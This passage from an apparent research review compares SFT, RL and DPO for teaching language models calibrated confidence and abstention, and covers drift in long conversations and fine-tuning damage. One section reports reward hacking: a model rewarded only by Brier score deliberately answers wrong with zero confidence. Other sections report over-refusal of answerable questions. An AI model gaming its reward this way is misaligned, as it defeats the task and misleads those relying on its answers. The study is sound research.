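SFT worked much better when the model learned to imitate grades of its own answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including general knowledge, school mathematics and classifying news. Some examples contained one of the model's own answers, the question "Is this answer correct?" and a "Yes" or "No" based on the answer key. For open-ended questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For multiple-choice and classification tasks, it was the probability of the chosen label.

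SFT, RL and direct preference optimisation (DPO) all used the same data. DPO trains a model to favour a preferred response over a rejected one.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| RL | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues say that RL and DPO degraded confidence. In their averages, only DPO reduced AUROC, and both slightly improved ECE. However, the original model had already gone through RL, so some of the damage may predate the experiment.

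The reward explains much of the difference. In RL, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. If its answer has a 70% chance of being right, always writing "Yes" gives an average reward of 0.7, while writing "Yes" 70% of the time gives only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 100% whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and towards zero otherwise. SFT pushes it towards 70%, because that is how often "Yes" follows such answers in the examples.

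The results on TriviaQA match this closely. Xie and colleagues divided the RL model's answers into ten groups by confidence. One group was 44% right with an average confidence of 1%, and the next was 67% right with an average confidence of 96%. In the SFT model, the corresponding groups were 44% and 64% right, with average confidences of 46% and 64%. RL had taught the model where to switch from low to high confidence, which was all it was rewarded for.

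Imitating these grades avoids a mismatch that comes from copying a teacher's traces, where each "Wait" responds to the teacher's reasoning rather than the student's. Here, each "No" means that the student's own answer was wrong, so SFT trains the student to say "No" as often as its answers were wrong.

The calibrated confidence was useful for deciding when to look up documents. When the SFT model looked them up only if its confidence was below 70%, it did so for 58% of TriviaQA questions and kept 95% of the accuracy gain from always doing so. But the test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training questions. The method also needs access to token probabilities, because a user who asked the model whether it was right would usually see "Yes" at both 55% and 95% confidence.

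### What reasoning training does to abstention

A model can also become more accurate while abstaining less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much medicine to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from, even in mathematics and science.

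Both of those reasoning models, s1.1 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were trained to imitate reasoning traces, so the 24% figure doesn't measure the effect of RL. To examine RL, the study used Tülu 3, whose developers published a version after each stage of training. SFT and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, although SFT sharply reduced it when the context lacked a necessary detail. The last stage, RL with rewards for checkable answers, reduced abstention.

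The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their traces but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training for definite, checkable answers biases models towards giving one. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

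### Rewards that pay for abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Its form of RL compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same question. If the reward separates only right answers from everything else, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn −1, so training doesn't favor either. With the new reward, the abstention earns more than the wrong answer and becomes more likely.

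The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without documents to consult. The last column is the share of answers the model gave that were right.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| SFT with "I don't know" examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
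| RL, right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| RL, with abstention at 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

SFT on correct answers and RL for correct answers both eliminated abstention. The two models that learned to abstain did so about equally often, but on very different questions. After SFT, the answers Llama still gave were no more accurate than those of the prompted model, so its abstentions were no better than random at avoiding wrong answers. With Qwen2.5 7B, SFT raised the accuracy of given answers from 27% to 46%, but RL reached 59%.

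The two methods also had different targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The SFT examples used "I don't know" only for questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts, and gave the correct answer for every other question, even one the model had got right only once. The reward made abstaining worthwhile whenever the model's chance of being right was below 50%.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) compared all three teaching methods on Qwen2.5 3B. Its unanswerable questions lacked a necessary fact, contained a false premise or had no known answer. On these questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining why the question couldn't be answered. It received a penalty of 1 for abstaining on an answerable question.

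| Method | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained why | Answerable: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% |
| SFT | 51.9% | 17.3% | 37.0% | 55.4% |
| SFT with more traces from DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4% | 24.1% | 63.6% | 47.1% |
| RL without SFT first | 65.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 53.3% |
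| SFT, then RL | 68.1% | 20.4% | 55.1% | 57.2% |

Liang, Zhai and Kang consider SFT followed by RL the best compromise, and it answered the most questions correctly among these methods. But how well a model times its abstentions depends on the difference between the two abstention rates, which was smaller for SFT followed by RL (48 points) than for RL alone (53) or SFT with more traces (54). Even five examples in the prompt produced a difference of 36 points.

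Imitation probably did better here than on Wei and colleagues' factual questions because the reason to abstain is often visible in the question. Goldberg expected imitation to work in such cases, since the teacher and student have the same information. RL alone taught the model when to abstain but rarely how to explain why, which broadly fits Schulman's view that examples and reward have different roles in training.

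When Liang, Zhai and Kang removed the unanswerable questions from training, the model could no longer get a reward by abstaining. It then answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly and abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. The target of training therefore matters as much as the method. A reward for correctness alone reinforces doubt that leads to a right answer, as in the self-checks that Ma and colleagues trained, but not doubt that ends in "I don't know".

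### Getting the reward right

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models. But these rewards can cause problems early in training, as *KARL* (2026) describes. On hard questions, where every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, abstaining always earns more than answering. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward and the model stops learning from that question.

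Rewards for stated confidence have a different loophole. If the only reward is a good Brier score, a model can score perfectly by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained with this reward ended with about 0.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.009. Adding a point for each right answer would remove the incentive to answer wrong. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would then earn 0.36 on average (0.6 minus an average Brier penalty of 0.24), while a deliberate error would still earn zero.

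In the same comparison, rewarding correctness alone left the model's stated confidence 46 points above its accuracy. Using a modified logarithmic score as the reward reduced ECE from 0.457 to 0.061, but AUROC was almost the same with both rewards (0.671 and 0.666). The logarithmic score corrected the model's general overconfidence without making its confidence much more useful for spotting errors.

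Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also found limits to how much a better reward could help. They gave Qwen3-14B a confidence threshold *t* with each question. The reward was 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. They tried four versions of RL, including one whose reward always used 75% instead of the requested threshold. None of the changes between versions consistently improved the results.

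A separate selector, trained on 8,000 of the model's own graded answers, worked better. On TriviaQA, a filter based on the original model's adjusted confidence let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. This is further evidence for learning from the model's own graded answers, though RL had only 504 training questions and the selector had 2,000. Terven and colleagues also tested the selector, without adjusting it, on another set of factual questions, NQ-Open. It still beat the original filter but scored worse than abstaining on every question.

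## Whether the habits last

Researchers usually test a taught habit soon after teaching it, with single questions in fresh conversations. In use, the habit has to last longer. As a conversation grows, later text can weaken the effect of the examples or instructions in the prompt. Training on other material can also overwrite what the model learned in fine-tuning.

### Drift in long conversations

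Most of the evidence on long conversations concerns instructions and personas, the characters or roles that a prompt assigns to a model. An early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), found significant drift from the instructions within as few as eight rounds, according to Leins, Haase and colleagues in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). The prompt's share of the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, also shrank. The two changes occurred together, but the study didn't establish that one caused the other.

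In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play characters such as HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds. They cut the dialogues at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut. The models gradually fell out of character, more so when the user wanted help with practical tasks than when the user interviewed the character. The dialogues fitted within the models' context limits, so this didn't happen because the prompt had dropped out of context.

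As their assigned characters faded, the models behaved more as they did without one. If epistemic habits fade in the same way, a habit shown only in the prompt will give way to whatever habit the model learned in training. That would favour fine-tuning over prompting for long conversations, but these experiments didn't test this. Default behaviour also changed in the practical dialogues, where even models without a character followed general instructions less well in later rounds.

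*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's usual assistant manner lasts through real coding work. The researchers gave 23 models the record of one coding session with 1,242 user turns, cut off at various points, and asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3. A model scored high if it said it had no preferences and low if it chose Python. For 17 of the models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after meaningless text of the same length.

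The drift often appeared at the earliest point measured and didn't build up steadily. Text from shuffled or unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the kind of text in the context seems to matter more than the amount.

A reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once, brought nearly all the models back close to the top of the scale. Part of it described the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, which almost supplies the answer to a question about favourite languages. The rest demonstrated how to reply with a one-line command. In a separate test of output formats, a reminder with the same structure but no persona worked just as well, so Ding and colleagues think the effect is a general reset.

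The size of the drift is uncertain. Over all 57 sessions in the collection, the model tested dropped by an average of only 0.165 points, and judge models from five families differed even on whether scores had fallen or risen. Results also vary widely among newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted. The main limitation of this evidence for epistemic habits is that "I don't have preferences" is a disclaimer about being an AI rather than a doubt about a claim. On plain factual questions, the models' manner barely changed.

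*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that coding kept three models close to their usual assistant character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the models' own processes moved them away from it. Its finding on coding may differ from that of Ding and colleagues because Lu and colleagues measured the models' internal activity during the conversation, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about preferences.

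Repeated reminders only partly help. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which models played a student with ADHD. Repeating the full description of the character cut the rate of drift from the character by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22–27%. Instructions from a separate monitoring model about which traits had become too weak or too strong cut it by 87%. This comparison favours the monitor, because the monitor had access to the role-playing model's scores on the same 18 items that the researchers used to measure drift.

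Leins and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can still answer in character when asked directly, even though it shows the character less in open conversation. A model might likewise keep giving sensible confidence figures on request after it has stopped expressing doubt unprompted.

### Calibration and abstention over several turns

Only a few studies have measured calibration or abstention beyond the first turn. The studies below tested habits the models already had, not habits the researchers had taught them.

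Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini a search tool and conversations of one to nine turns, keeping the final question the same. When all the earlier questions were unanswerable, the model abstained about as often in long conversations as in short ones. When they were answerable, it abstained less as the conversation grew. The earlier turns seem to work as in-context demonstrations, so eight answered questions serve as eight examples of answering, which work against any caution in the prompt.

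In a separate test on single questions, the same researchers put examples of abstaining in the prompt. Averaged over six models, correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. They didn't test how long the examples keep working during a run of answerable questions.

Pressure from a user can quickly damage calibration. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions, then sent messages meant to talk them out of their answers. The table shows the ECE of their stated confidence before and after the first such message.

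| Model | TriviaQA, turn 1 | TriviaQA, turn 2 | SciQ, turn 1 | SciQ, turn 2 | Natural Questions, turn 1 | Natural Questions, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.417 | 0.151 | 0.321 | 0.417 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.436 | 0.582 | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.339 | 0.458 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.264 | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.198 | 0.481 | 0.474 |

Calibration got worse in eight of the nine cases. A closer look at Llama showed that it changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse and was more overconfident after the message.

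Much of the error seems to come from having the persuasive message in the context. The researchers measured Llama's confidence by the probability of its answer's tokens. For second-turn answers on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.264 with the message in the context and 0.081 with only the original question. A developer could therefore check an answer from later in a conversation by scoring it with only the original question in the context.

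Confidence should sometimes rise during a conversation, because the user may supply useful information. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guessing games in which each turn added a clue. To separate the effect of information from the effect of conversation length, it also replaced a clue with an exchange that added no information. When Llama 3.1 70B had to guess a city, its average stated confidence rose from 71% to 84% after a real clue, but only to 74% after an empty exchange. The model was responding to information, but it was far too confident throughout, since only about 19% of its guesses were right.

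The evidence on neutral follow-up questions is weak. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 over five turns. Stated confidence on factual questions stayed near 100% throughout. On open-ended questions, Claude's fell by about 9 percentage points and GPT-5.2's rose by about 3. The study used only five questions of each kind per model, and GPT-5.2's expected calibration error jumped from 0.059 to 0.629 between the fourth and fifth turns, so the results are too noisy to show a trend.

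Conversations between two models become more agreeable as they go on. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in turns 18 to 20. Rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06, and hedging also became less common. These scores measure how often the models hedged or objected, but not whether they did so at the right moments.

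Probes that read a model's internal signals of doubt may also need retraining for conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect unanswerable single questions didn't carry over to conversations in which the user reveals a task bit by bit. Probes could detect missing information in such conversations, but no better than a simple classifier based on the words in the user's messages. Zhang, Li and colleagues had more success training a probe on the conversations themselves, keeping expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.10 at each turn.

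### Honesty lost and recovered

Later fine-tuning can make a model stop admitting ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (November 2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The model became much less likely to decline the questions it should decline on FalseQA, a test that includes questions with false premises. Schulman's argument predicts this result if the training examples always give an answer, whether or not the model has learned it.

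The model might have lost the ability to recognise unanswerable questions, or only the habit of saying that it didn't know the answer. Shi and colleagues first trained the fine-tuned model on examples of saying "I don't know", and its honesty score rebounded sharply after about 60 gradient steps (updates of the weights). To test whether the ability had been there all along, they then trained linear probes on the internal activity of the model as it was after the HotpotQA training but before the "I don't know" training. The probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer, and probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one.

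They conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express what it knew about its limits, not the knowledge itself. Sixty updates seem too few to teach a model which of countless questions it can answer. If the model already represents which ones it can answer, the new training only has to reconnect that representation to its output.

But a few updates could also teach a model to say "I don't know" more often to everything. The paper's two measures help to distinguish these explanations. F1 combines the precision and recall of abstention, and the refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. If half of FalseQA's questions are unanswerable, the two measures together imply roughly the following refusal rates:

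| Treatment of the model | F1 | Refusal gap, points | Implied refusals, unanswerable | Implied refusals, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA training only | 56.5% | 23.3 | 50% | 26% |
| Examples of abstaining in the prompt | 16.2% | 7.1 | 9% | 2% |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the HotpotQA training | 67.1% | 2.3 | 99% | 97% |
| "I don't know" training afterwards | 68.6% | 20.9 | 86% | 65% |

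After the "I don't know" training, the model refused far more often, but the gap was slightly smaller than before. A model that refused every question would score 66.7% on F1, so a score of 68.6% is weak evidence that the model can choose when to refuse. Averaged over five test sets, the gap did grow, but only from 31.1 to 33.4 points. These figures are from after the full retraining, not from step 60, but they suggest that retraining mostly restored how often the model refuses, rather than its ability to choose when.

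When "I don't know" examples were mixed into the original fine-tuning, the model kept saying "I don't know" but almost lost the ability to say it at the right times. Putting examples in the prompt instead made the model refuse less often than it did without them. Shi and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had weakened the model's ability to learn from context.

The probe may be detecting odd questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge, because a false premise is often visible in the question. In that case, it could work just as well after fine-tuning even if the model had become worse at recognising which ordinary facts it hasn't learned.

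Shi and colleagues' remedy resets selected neurons to the values they had before fine-tuning, then adjusts them so that the model's activity on 128 examples resembles the original model's. This raised the average refusal gap to 42.6 points, the largest of any method they tried, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.7% to 30.3%). The gain is useful, but it can't show that the ability survived fine-tuning, because the restored values come from the original model, which had it.

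A better test of whether the habit survived fine-tuning would give the same 60 updates to a model that never had the habit. If that model learned to decline the right questions just as quickly, the speed of recovery would not be evidence that any of the habit had survived.

### Fine-tuning that preserves calibration

A developer can also try to prevent the damage. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, adjust the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the forgetting caused by a small update has an upper limit roughly proportional to the learning rate η times the square root of the loss *L*, the model's current error on the new material. With a constant learning rate, the limit is highest at the start, when the loss is greatest. Their method, FINCH, keeps the product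 constant:

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}}$$

Here κ is a constant that the developer chooses. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. An upper limit doesn't show how much a model will actually forget, so the case for the method rests on experiments. In one, the researchers taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors:

| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four general tests, points |
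|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA by 13.9 points, compared with 2.6 for FINCH. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect made-up content, the score fell by 9.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and rose by 3.3 with FINCH. Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH also preserved confidence calibration better.

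Invented facts make this a demanding test, because every example trains the model to assert something it hasn't learned. But the experiment measured how well the model kept its existing calibration, not whether FINCH would preserve a previously taught habit of abstaining or stating confidence.

### A test of durability

To find out whether a taught habit lasts, a researcher could put one fixed set of questions to the model at turn 1 and turn 50, both before and after unrelated fine-tuning. The test would work as follows:

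1. Choose several hundred questions that the model hasn't trained on, including some it usually gets wrong and some with no answer. Draw them from several subjects, since training on stated confidence carries over only partly to new ones.
2. Prepare a 49-turn conversation about ordinary work. Add each question to a separate copy of it, as Ding and colleagues did, so that no question affects the next. Test at turn 5 too, because drift can start early.
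3. Repeat the test with meaningless text of the same length and with a conversation full of answered questions. This separates the effects of length, content and a run of confident answers.
4. Fine-tune the model on unrelated material, such as coding problems, and ask all the questions again. Grade the new answers, because accuracy may have changed.
5. Record the doubts that the model volunteers separately from the confidence it states on request.
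6. Run the same test on a copy of the model that never learned the habit.

The analysis has to cover timing as well as frequency. Suppose that a model answers 200 questions and gets 80 wrong each time, with these invented results:

| Condition | Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted | All answers doubted | Share of doubts on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, before fine-tuning | 56 of 80 | 12 of 120 | 34% | 82% |
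| Turn 50, before fine-tuning | 28 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 17% | 82% |
| Turn 1, after fine-tuning | 27 of 80 | 41 of 120 | 34% | 40% |
| Turn 50, after fine-tuning | 14 of 80 | 20 of 120 | 17% | 41% |

The long conversation halved the number of doubts, but those that remained still fell mostly on errors. Fine-tuning left the number unchanged, but the doubts then fell on errors no more often than chance would predict, given that 40% of all the answers were wrong. A researcher who only counted doubts would see the decline after the conversation and miss the damage from fine-tuning.

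The two kinds of damage also need different repairs. If a model doubts too rarely but still at the right moments, a reminder might be enough. The researcher would need to check how the reminder affects accuracy, since supplying a distilled prompt again can turn right answers into wrong ones. If the model no longer doubts at the right moments, it probably needs new training on its own graded answers. A control with shuffled labels, like Cacioli's, would show whether that training had restored the timing of the doubts or only their wording.
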